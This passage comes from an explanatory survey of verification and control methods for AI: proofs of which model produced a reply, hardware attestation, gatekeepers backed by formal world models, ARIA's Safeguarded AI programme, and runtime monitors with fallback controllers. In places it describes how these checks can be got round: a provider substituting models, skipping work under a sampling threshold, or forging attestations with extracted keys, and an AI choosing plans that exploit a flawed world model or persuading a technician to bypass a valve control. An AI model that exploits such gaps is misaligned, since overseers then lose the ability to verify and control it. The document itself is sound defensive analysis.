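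FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. That is more than 5,000 times slower, although the hardware may have differed. FlashProve handles requests in batches of 24, and each batch takes nearly four minutes, so it is better suited to audits than to live conversation.

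The proofs also cover less than a user might expect. By default, each one checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token window. An optional policy checks every token of a reply with no measurable loss of speed, but it accepts tokens that are not the model's first choice, within configured limits. Ticong warns that passing this looser check does not establish how the text was generated. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which many chatbots use to select words, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

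To attach exact proofs to its replies, an honest provider would have to serve the integer model itself, rather than keep its usual software and add the proofs afterwards. The FlashProve team scored 192 ordinary floating-point replies, and none matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. Solberg reports that the integer and 16-bit versions differ at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 tries if the differences were independent.

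FlashProve has a C++ verifier for daily use and a slow one in Lean. Its developers proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by their soundness theorem, and the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. But the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. No formal proof covers the prover. A bug in the prover should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, because their secrecy depends on how the prover masks its data.

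### Proving every reply or a sample

If serving a reply takes one unit of GPU time, proving it takes another 72. A company that serves its customers with 1,000 GPUs would need 72,000 more to prove every reply. If it proved only a random share q of replies, the average total would be 1 + 72q units per reply, or 1.72 for a 1% sample. At FlashProve's heaviest load, the same sample would bring the average to 1.94.

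These figures probably overstate the overhead for long replies. The baseline is the time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, takes to process a prompt, and writing text usually takes more GPU time per token than reading it. Solberg instead gives a price of 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request to the 32-billion-parameter model. At that price, proving a million such requests would cost $64,000, and proving a 1% sample of them would cost $640.

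What a sample can detect depends on how often the provider cheats. If the provider substitutes another model for m replies, and each proof request would expose a substitution, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^m:

| Share of replies proved | GPU time, with serving alone as 1 | One substituted reply | 100 substituted replies | 1,000 substituted replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
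| 1% | 1.72 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.07 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

Checking a 1% sample of replies would almost certainly expose a provider that routes a thousand customers to a cheaper model, but it would probably miss an attacker who replaces one reply to tell a water company that a failing pump is healthy. For a few high-stakes replies, it makes more sense to prove which model produced each one.

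Sampling works only if the auditor picks which replies to check after the provider has committed to them, and counts a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise the provider could use the real model only when it expects a check, or cheat and blame the missing proof on a technical fault.

The calculation also fails if a proof checks too little of the reply. In Solberg's tests, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 95.5% of positions, so checking one token would usually miss that substitution. With a 1% sample and 1,000 substituted replies, the chance of detection would fall from over 99.99% to about 36%. Checking every token against the original's exact choice would reverse most of that drop.

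Song proposes sampling within a reply. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model, records the calculation, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. The default threshold for σ is 0.5, so a provider could skip just under half of the work in every reply, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song has generated complete proofs only for models much smaller than Maverick, and the paper is a single-author preprint, so the design needs independent review before anyone relies on it.

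A checker that may see the weights can do without proofs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider send a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, which can reveal an unauthorised change to the model. A regulator with a copy of the weights could use this method, but customers of a closed model could not.

### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, and that software can then hash the model's weights. The user sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes so that the provider can't reuse an old statement. The user then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.

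Attestation adds far less overhead than a proof because the model can keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long prompts. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that running a language model in an H100's protected mode added less than 7% to the time for most typical queries. FlashProve adds about 7,200%.

However, the user has to trust the chip, its firmware, the manufacturer's keys and the measurement software. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable when the concern is a remote hacker, but a provider that wants to deceive its customers may own the machine and have physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's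 memory traffic and extract the keys Intel processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a server is running.

Attestation is further along in commercial use than proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as available in modern processors and some AI chips. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for it in June 2025, and Google launched Private AI Compute that November. These projects are mainly about secrecy. Anthropic says its goals are to protect model weights from theft and to show that user data stays private. Showing a customer which model answered would also require a published hash of the weights and someone to vouch for it.

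Proofs of inference are still prototypes. Attestable, which launched in August 2026 with $20 million, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code. According to noze, Attestable labels these results alpha. Solberg's Sable covers whole replies, including random sampling, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

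A provider could combine the two methods by attesting every reply and proving a random 1%. Forging attestations on a large scale would then be risky. The attestations and proofs would have to refer to the same integer model, which may be practical, since Solberg's serving software generated text at 79% of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version when handling 32 requests at once.

### Identity and safety

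A valid proof of inference shows that the committed weights produce the reply from the prompt, but it does not show that the reply is true or safe. If training has left a dangerous flaw in the weights, the provider's commitment includes that flaw. If an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance report and the model obeys it, the proof still succeeds, because the report was part of the prompt. Evaluators and monitors have to judge the reply separately.

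The same weights can behave very differently under different hidden instructions, so an evaluator's results may not carry over if the provider changes those instructions. Song's design commits to the hidden instructions as well as the weights.

A proof also does not rule out that the provider is running other models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks such proofs could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". An inspector could use them to check the replies a company submits, but would need other evidence to find a model that the company runs in secret.

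Valid proofs would show the water company that its operators are using the same weights that gave the evaluator ten false answers in 2,000. When the model reports that a pump is healthy, the operators would still have to inspect the pump to find out whether the report is true.

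## Checking an AI's actions against a formal model of the world

Suppose the water company has proved that its language model cannot change the valve code, and can prove which weights produced each report. The operators still can't tell from these proofs whether the model's next command will leave the town short of water. That depends on the level in the tank, the supply main and the town's consumption, so a proof that it won't needs a mathematical description of all three.

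Dalrymple and colleagues built their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, around such descriptions. A guaranteed safe system comes with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that establishes how well the system meets the specification within the model. Without a world model, they point out, a verifier can check only inputs and outputs, such as "at this reading the command is 'shut'". People usually care about outcomes, such as "the town has water".

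Under this definition, the specification should express a level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification, and it should be conservative where it cannot be exact.

### Levels of model, specification and guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Applied to the tank, the scale looks like this:

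| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions implicit in the training data | A network that has learned from past operation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network that predicts the level |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | Software that proposes models of the pipes and the town's demand |
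| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that the engineers have read and approved |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | An equation for the level, derived from fluid mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The valve code outputs "shut" at every reading above 9.8 metres |

A system at level 0 has no model because nobody has written the assumptions down. Level 5 needs no assumptions about the world, since the property concerns only what the code computes. One system can use different levels for different parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for sensors, but accept that nobody can model social behaviour as rigorously.

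Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For AI that deals with human users, the economy or an ecosystem, hand-written models may never be accurate enough, and the paper discusses three alternatives. Language models could write the world model as a program that people can read, although it might predict badly. Researchers could infer a distribution of models from data, which in principle avoids false confidence in new situations, but the exact calculation usually takes too much computation. Or they could derive models from fundamental physics, which would take an immense amount of computation. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to observe.

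The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Suppose the rule is that contaminated water must never leave the tank. At level 1, a panel of people judges the AI by intuition. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets the rule as an English sentence. At level 4, engineers write "if the water is contaminated, the outlet is shut" in formal logic, but a trained network decides what counts as contaminated, so a proof is only as reliable as that network. At level 5, an AI system drafts the definition of "contaminated" in parts, and people audit every part.

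Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the AI system can satisfy completely. An instruction to maximise some quantity without limit does not qualify, because the system could always gain by increasing it further, perhaps in conditions that the model describes badly.

Guarantees vary in strength too. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. The next strongest is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest that the framework accepts is an estimate of that limit that approaches the correct value with more computation. Such an estimate may still be wrong when an operator has to decide.

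### The gatekeeper

In this framework, nobody needs to understand how the AI system works if a small trusted program, called a gatekeeper, stands between it and the valve. The AI proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action is safe. The gatekeeper checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro describe this as an extension of proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis for much simpler properties of programs.

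Suppose the specification requires the level to stay between 2 and 10 metres. According to the world model, an open valve raises the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and the town's use lowers it by at most 0.05 metres a minute. At a reading of 7 metres, the language model proposes to open the valve for 10 minutes and then shut it for 50. Its proof shows that the level can rise to at most 7 + 10 × 0.2 = 9 metres and, even if nothing flows in, can fall to no less than 7 − 60 × 0.05 = 4 metres. The gatekeeper checks both calculations and runs the schedule.

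If the language model had requested 20 minutes, the upper limit would have been 11 metres and the gatekeeper would have rejected the request. If the main normally delivers only 0.1 metres a minute, the tank would really have reached no more than 9 metres, but the gatekeeper cannot rely on that. Its world model is a sound over-approximation, which means it includes everything the real tank can do and some things the tank will never do. This keeps the proof valid when nobody knows the exact inflow, but it also makes the gatekeeper reject some harmless actions.

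A verifier could instead check the AI's whole policy once, before use. The engineers would need a new proof after each retraining, whereas proofs about single actions stay valid however the AI changes. To check single actions, though, the gatekeeper needs the current state of the plant, enough time to finish each check, and a safe fallback when it refuses an action. With the valve shut at 7 metres, the town has 100 minutes before the level falls to 2 metres.

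In more complex plants, the proof may be a certificate, a formula whose existence implies the property. Suppose the inflow is random. The AI looks for a function V that is at least 0 in every state, is at least 1 in every flooded state, and never increases on average from one minute to the next. If V is 0.001 now, the chance that the tank ever floods is at most one in a thousand. If more than one run in a thousand ended in a flooded state, the average final value of V across all runs would be above 0.001. Mathematicians call V a supermartingale.

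An AI system can search for V. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the British research programme she directs, Ammann accepts that a conventional proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may not be achievable. She considers neural certificates, in which V is itself a trained network, a promising alternative. The checker must then prove inequalities about a neural network, so the engineers would want the network used for V to be as small as possible.

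### The case that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro make by far the boldest claim for this approach. They start by arguing that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so people need to control only what reaches a valve, a drone or a laboratory machine.

Testing cannot secure such machines against an adversary more capable than the testers, because the adversary will find flaws they missed. With a proof, neither the adversary's intelligence nor the honesty of the system that wrote the proof matters, since even a superintelligent system cannot construct a valid proof of a false theorem. People could let an AGI they distrust design its own restraints, then check the design on cheap, simple hardware.

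In the strongest form of the argument, Tegmark and Omohundro claim that only proof can give people extremely good reason to expect safety, and that with human extinction at stake we should not settle for less. Other methods might still lead to a world that turns out to be safe, so the argument does not imply that every unproved system will end in disaster.

The paper gives the example of terrorists who want an AGI's help to make and spread a virus. Provably safe infrastructure could stop them at several stages. The design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it was harmless, data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, the DNA synthesiser would not fill the order, and the drones would not fly. Each machine would contain what the paper calls a provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal rule before the machine acts. Nuclear weapons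 and biohazard laboratories would get this hardware first, followed by the chips that run AGI and the factories that make them.

The argument makes a good case that only proof could guarantee safety against a superintelligent adversary, but it does not establish that proof would be enough. The adversary could look for false assumptions in the proof instead of untested flaws, and a proof about a DNA synthesiser assumes a great deal about the physical machine. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware. This would leave fewer assumptions to attack, and perhaps none that the adversary could exploit over a network, but some would remain.

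The plan also needs nearly universal adoption. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to refuse to run code that lacks a proof of compliance. A manufacturer outside the agreement could sell chips that run any code. Tegmark and Omohundro also consider neural networks too messy to verify. They expect the most powerful systems eventually to run as ordinary code extracted from the networks with AI's help, but developers have so far kept deploying the networks.

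### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest attempt to build gatekeepers, putting £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, designed the programme and led it until Ammann took over.

As Ammann describes it, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. Some teams would create tools for writing world models and checking proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the AI itself. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's funding page for the programme, other teams would apply the gatekeeper to problems such as energy networks, clinical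 trials and telecommunications.

ARIA dropped the £18 million AI project in 2025, shortly before applications closed, and redirected the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the project was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that he would more likely than not have chosen no team.

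ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, though the first-round projects could finish. These applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that hypothesis had since proved false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

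In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple called a formally verified firewall his "current leading hypothesis" for a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires, and the firewall would protect those connections. ARIA's eventual call for proposals for the programme is broader than this.

That call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for AI-assisted verification of security software. Between three and six teams will build components, and another team will attack them in the seventh week of every eight-week cycle. Critical infrastructure is one area of interest, alongside operating systems and browsers, the software that serves AI models, and proof checkers. ARIA is particularly interested in parts that operators can add to old systems without redesigning them, such as verified network boundaries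 and remote-access software. Its examples include a secure login service and a program that decides which devices may join an encrypted network. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners.

ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because it is easier to model. In the call, ARIA defines "pure cyber" as attacks that work by sending bits through wires, and argues that engineers can in principle describe every way such an attack might get in. The definition excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit incorrect settings, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical emissions. On the estimate ARIA uses, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all pure cyber attacks would still leave 60–70% of the cost.

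Work on wider world models continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on certificates based on supermartingales, a framework for modelling random systems, and the certification of AI agents in the world. The theory teams are to write a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and certificates. ARIA also highlights an applied team that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and used what it learned to build a library of mathematical models. The programme ends in late 2027, and these are still early steps towards AI whose control of a physical system is backed by a proof.

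### The arithmetic of model error

A proof's value depends on the chance that its world model is adequate, meaning that the model allows for whatever actually happens. Harm can occur while the model is adequate or while it is not, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is adequate) + P(model inadequate).

Suppose a verifier has proved that the risk is at most one in a million, and the engineers have 1% doubt about the model. The right-hand side is 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Proving a risk of at most one in a billion would leave the bound at about 1%, but halving the doubt about the model would lower it to about 0.5%.

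This is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If it did so in one case in a thousand, the total risk would be about one in 90,000. Assuming such a low rate would be dangerous with a capable AI system, because a system that searches through many plans for one that passes the gatekeeper and achieves its goal may favour plans that work only because the model is wrong.

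The 1% figure needs supporting evidence. An engineer who ran 300 independent trials of the whole system without a failure could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. A proof is useful when people have better evidence for the model than they could collect for the new system. Engineers have relied on the same laws of electricity and fluid flow in many plants, and a proof lets them apply that experience to a new controller with no record of its own. A proof doesn't provide this benefit when the model has no comparable record.

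The risk that the model is wrong also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. A plan with a proof covering n steps is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If a step lasts a minute and ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.994% for an hour but only 59% for a year. Proving the plan safe one hour at a time doesn't change the yearly figure, because the year still has 525,600 steps. It helps if somebody also compares the model with fresh measurements between proofs and stops the plant when they disagree.

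Another remedy is to use two models and accept only actions that are safe in both. If each model has a 1% chance of being inadequate, and their errors are independent, both will be inadequate only once in 10,000 cases. Safety engineers use the same calculation for redundant sensors. But the errors may not be independent, since two models built by people who read the same textbook may well omit the same thing.

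### Objections to the world model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in a physical world that nobody has fully described. Drones and self-driving cars come with no proof that they will never crash, although such a proof would be very valuable to their makers.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model also need not be exact. A limit such as "at most 0.2 metres a minute" may be true of an inflow that nobody can predict. This defends the method well but the word "guaranteed" less well, because a customer who hears it may not realise how much depends on that figure.

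A more serious objection is that the most worrying threats involve biology and human behaviour, which are hard to model in this way. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require a far better simulation of the human body than biologists can build. For misinformation, it is not even clear whose mind one would have to simulate.

One answer is to reduce what the model has to predict. If a synthesiser makes only the DNA sequences on an approved list, nobody has to predict what every sequence does. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict a particular person, but the result depends on which behaviours the set includes. If it includes everything the tank's technician could do, it includes bypassing the valve code after reading an e-mail, so no e-mail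 from the AI is provably safe. If the engineers exclude that behaviour, they are making an assumption about his psychology. The method works when human behaviour has physical limits, such as how fast the town can draw water, but works badly when the danger is that the AI will persuade someone to do something harmful.

Even a good model needs facts about the current state of the world, and critics doubt that anyone can measure enough of them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone cannot supply these facts, and recommend inferring them cautiously from data. If a reading from the tank may be off by 5 centimetres, the gatekeeper can add 5 centimetres to it and lose almost nothing. For a human body, the equivalent margin would have to cover so many possible states that the gatekeeper might reject every drug.

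Dalrymple and colleagues also have a more ambitious reply to doubts about modelling. They argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as they do in the most alarming scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I don't think this follows. An AI system needs only one plan that works, while a gatekeeper's model must be right about every plan the gatekeeper accepts. The AI's predictions may also come from a black box that nobody can audit, like the simulators at level 1.

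A proof may also fail to describe the actual machine. A buyer can recheck the proof for a synthesiser, but may have no way of knowing whether the factory built the machine as described or whether someone has altered it since. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because a regulator who accepts a supplier's proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question. Attestation and proofs of inference address part of the problem for software. Physical parts need inspection, probably more than once.

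Some critics object more to how advocates present the method than to its mathematics. Advocates point to closed domains such as aircraft controllers and medical devices when arguing that the method is feasible, but describe general AI that writes, persuades and invents when arguing that it is necessary. The critics add that a real guarantee would make the runtime monitors in the same proposals unnecessary.

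The point about monitors is easy to answer, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. The rest of the criticism is fair when applied to Tegmark and Omohundro, who claim that proof can control AGI. Defenders of the wider agenda say they want proofs to be one of several safety methods. On that view, a verified valve controller is worth having even if it does nothing about persuasion, because it removes one way of causing harm. ARIA now justifies its programme on much the same grounds.

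### Did AI's help come too late?

Advocates expect AI to do most of the difficult work. Critics reply that any AI able to model biology or human behaviour well enough would be the kind of system the proofs are meant to control, so it could not help until the proofs were already needed. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, writing that a model of human behaviour that was both interpretable and highly accurate would itself be an AGI.

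The objection has not held up for proof writing. AI agents wrote millions of lines of machine-checked proof in 2026, before anyone had a superintelligent system. ARIA's call for proposals cites an earlier benchmark in which language models were given 12,504 specifications and had to write programs along with their proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% of those in a verified form of Rust and 27% of those in Lean. Because the benchmark supplied every specification, it did not test whether the models could write specifications themselves.

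World modelling has not become easier in the same way. AI agents have helped describe processors in Lean, but engineers designed those processors, wrote manuals for them and can test a description against the chip. No manual exists for an epidemic or a conversation. Even for processors, ARIA finds large gaps. The definition of a processor's instructions is usually a prose document hundreds of pages long, and its ambiguities emerge when two implementations disagree. Describing how memory behaves when several processor cores use it at once is still a research problem.

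One reason for the difference is that a proof checker immediately shows whether a proof is valid. Dalrymple notes in the 2025 interview that this check is hard for an AI system to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case. Developers can therefore train AI models on vast numbers of attempted proofs. Nobody has a similar program for checking whether a model of the world is true. A modeller has to compare predictions with measurements, which may take months and will never cover every case. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would catch contradictions, but a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong.

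Part of ARIA's original plan was too late for a different reason, and making proofs easier to produce does not change that. ARIA wanted to demonstrate gatekeepers while developers might still be persuaded to hold back high-risk AI, but the developers released powerful systems first.

### A grid controller and a biological question

Suppose an AI system decides how much power each generator and battery on a national grid should supply. The grid's frequency is 50 hertz while supply matches demand, and falls when supply is short. If we ignore smaller effects, it falls at

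50 × ΔP / (2E) hertz per second,

where ΔP is the shortfall in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. With E at 150, the sudden loss of a 1-gigawatt power station makes the frequency fall by about 0.17 hertz a second.

Suppose the specification is that the frequency never falls below 49.5 hertz, and the assumption in the model is that at most 1 gigawatt of supply fails at once. If batteries can replace that gigawatt within one second, the frequency stops falling at about 49.83 hertz. The gatekeeper can accept any schedule that keeps 1 gigawatt of fast batteries in reserve and at least 50 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in the generators, because the frequency then falls by at most half a hertz in that second. The AI can choose the cheapest schedule that meets both conditions. A real proof would also have to cover voltages, overloaded lines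 and much else, but engineers have equations for those too.

If two such stations fail together, the batteries cover only half the loss and the frequency reaches 49.5 hertz in two seconds, even with E at 150. The proof did not cover this case, but grid operators keep records of failures. They can use them to estimate how often such double failures happen, put that number into the model-error bound, and decide whether to pay for more batteries.

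Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant why a bacterial culture keeps dying. The same answer might help a student pass a course or help someone who is trying to grow a dangerous organism.

| | Grid controller | Biological advice |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | Power settings within fixed ranges | Any text |
| What the model must describe | Generators, lines, demand and failures | The person asking, their equipment, the organism and its effects on people |
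| Specification | Frequency stays above 49.5 hertz | The advice leads to no serious harm |
| Knowledge of the current state | Continuous measurements | Whatever the person chooses to reveal |
| Evidence about model error | Records of past failures | No comparable record |

If the gatekeeper's model assumes the person might do anything with the answer, the gatekeeper will refuse almost every useful reply, because almost any of them could contribute to harm. If the model assumes the person is honest, the gatekeeper will accept the reply, but the proof will show only that honest people do no harm with it. To do better, the gatekeeper would need a reliable way to judge intentions from a conversation. Without evidence to estimate the model's error, P(model inadequate) could be as high as 1, which would make the bound useless.

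Engineers have a better chance of proving something about a later step, such as DNA synthesis. They could specify that the synthesiser makes only sequences on a list approved by biosafety experts. The world model would then mostly describe the machine, because the experts would deal with the biology when they drew up the list. The experts could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, and a determined person might join approved sequences into one that is not on the list. The proof also would not protect against someone who has an unrestricted synthesiser, or someone who needs only a natural organism and good advice.

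## Runtime monitors with a verified fallback controller

When a gatekeeper refuses an AI's command, something else has to control the plant. For the tank, a few lines of code that shut the valve are enough. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a second controller that can fly it. In the standard arrangement, an unverified controller runs the plant most of the time while a runtime monitor watches the plant. The monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the plant can leave its safe region, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the unverified one.

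### From a formula to a monitor

To build a monitor, engineers first write the condition it should check in a precise language. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If p and r are statements about a single moment, such as "the valve is shut", then

- G p means that p holds now and at every later step,
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step,
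- X p means that p holds at the next step, and
- p U r means that r holds sooner or later, and p holds at every step until then.

A program can compile such a formula into a monitor. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the monitor as a finite machine that reads observations one at a time and, after each, outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known". The first two outputs are final.

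Take the rule that the valve must be shut one step after any high reading, written G(high → X shut). Its monitor needs only three states:

1. No high reading is waiting for a response. A high reading moves the machine to state 2.
2. The valve must now be shut. If it is open, the machine moves to state 3. If it is shut, the machine stays in state 2 after another high reading and returns to state 1 after a normal one.
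3. Someone or something has broken the rule, and the machine stays here.

The monitor outputs "not yet known" in states 1 and 2 and "violated" in state 3. It stores only its current state, so a small processor can run it for years. It can never output "satisfied", because a violation may still come. A monitor for the formula "shut U checked", which requires the valve to stay shut until an engineer has checked the sensor, can output either "satisfied" or "violated".

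The tank's refill requirement is G F full in this notation. Since a later refill or a later failure is always possible, its monitor will output "not yet known" forever. Bollig calls a record "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a definite verdict. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly records. Every safety property is monitorable, but G F full is not, because every record is ugly for it.

Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) argue in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that a formula can be worth checking even if it isn't monitorable. For example, "X full or G F full" means that a tank is full at the second step or is full infinitely often. A monitor can confirm the formula if the tank is full at the second step, but otherwise it will never reach an answer.

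Real monitors also miss some of what happens. Suppose the seal of the inlet valve tears, and no sensor measures the seal. If the leak never affects a reading, no monitor can detect it. If it always affects the readings eventually, a monitor will detect it, but perhaps only after the flood. Engineers need a limit on this delay to prevent a flood, but Bollig gives an example in which the observer always learns of the fault eventually and the delay has no limit.

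They also need a way to act on the alarm. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* distinguishes monitoring, which detects a violation, from enforcement, which makes the system comply.

### The Simplex architecture

In April 2026, a prototype of the YFQ-42 military drone crashed. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the crash to a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Engineers often have to choose between a new controller that performs better and an old one they understand.

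The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, lets engineers use an unverified controller with a verified one as a fallback. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *GURU* (2026) lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft.

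The architecture has a complex controller, a fallback controller and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. The fallback need not do the same job as the complex controller. An aircraft's fallback might only fly straight and level. Engineers set up the switch in four steps:

1. They find a region R of safe states and prove that the fallback, starting anywhere in R, keeps the plant in R.
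2. They find T, the longest time from one decision until the fallback could take effect if the next decision went against the complex controller. T includes the wait for the next reading and the time the machinery takes to respond.
3. For each state x, they calculate Reach(x, T), the set of all states the plant could get to within T, whatever the complex controller commands.
4. After each reading, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only if Reach(x, T) ⊆ R.

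The proof that the monitor always switches in time is by induction. Suppose the monitor has just left the complex controller in charge. If it switches after the next reading, the fallback takes effect within T of the earlier decision, so the plant is still in R, and the fallback keeps it there. If it doesn't switch, the same argument applies from the new reading. The plant therefore never leaves R if it starts in a state that passes the check.

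For a simple plant, engineers can turn step 3 into a fixed threshold. For other plants, a computer has to calculate the reachable states while the plant runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this calculation has to fit within the available computing time. If it doesn't finish in time, the safe choice is to switch to the fallback controller.

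A small R makes the system safe but not very useful, because the complex controller can rarely act. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address this problem for mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and determining during operation which are safe in the current situation. This lets the complex controller act more often. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when the complex controller had learned by imitating examples.

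### The threshold for the tank

The tank's valve has so far shut instantly. Suppose instead that it takes 30 seconds to close, that the sensor gives a reading every second, and that a larger supply pipe can raise the level by up to 0.02 metres a second. To be cautious, the engineers treat the valve as fully open until it has closed. Then T is 31 seconds, and the water can rise by

31 × 0.02 = 0.62 metres

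in that time. The limit is 10 metres, so the monitor must switch when the reading goes above 9.38. In the worst case, a reading of exactly 9.38 leaves the complex controller in charge, the next reading is 9.40, and the valve finishes closing 30 seconds later with the water at 10.00. The old threshold of 9.8 metres would have let the level reach 10.42.

Suppose the inflow doubles to 0.04 metres a second. From a reading of 9.38 metres, the water rises 1.24 metres to 10.62 metres before the valve closes. The tank overflows even though the sensor, the monitor and the valve all worked as specified.

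The engineers could plan for the larger inflow by switching at 8.76 metres, but they would permanently lose another 62 centimetres of storage. They could also buy a valve that closes in 14.5 seconds, which would make 9.38 metres safe again. It would be cheaper to have the monitor shut the existing valve whenever the level rises too fast. That valve would still need 30 seconds to close, so this works only if the surge begins while the level is fairly low. If each reading may be off by 5 centimetres either way, confirming a surge takes about 11 seconds, and the surge would have to begin below about 8.4 metres. The ordinary threshold would also have to drop to 9.33 metres.

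A fallback that only shuts the valve can't stay in control for long. If the town's use lowers the tank's level by 0.05 metres a minute, the level will drop from 9.38 to 2 metres in about two and a half hours. A better fallback would open the valve at 4 metres and shut it at 9. Its proof would need to assume a minimum inflow as well as a maximum, because opening the valve won't refill the tank if the main is empty.

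### Shields

Simplex takes control away from the complex controller altogether, while a shield blocks only the controller's unsafe actions and lets it choose among the rest. Researchers mostly use shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, by trial and error.

To build a shield, researchers need a model of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The risk of taking action a in state s is the chance of an eventual violation if everything after a is done as safely as possible:

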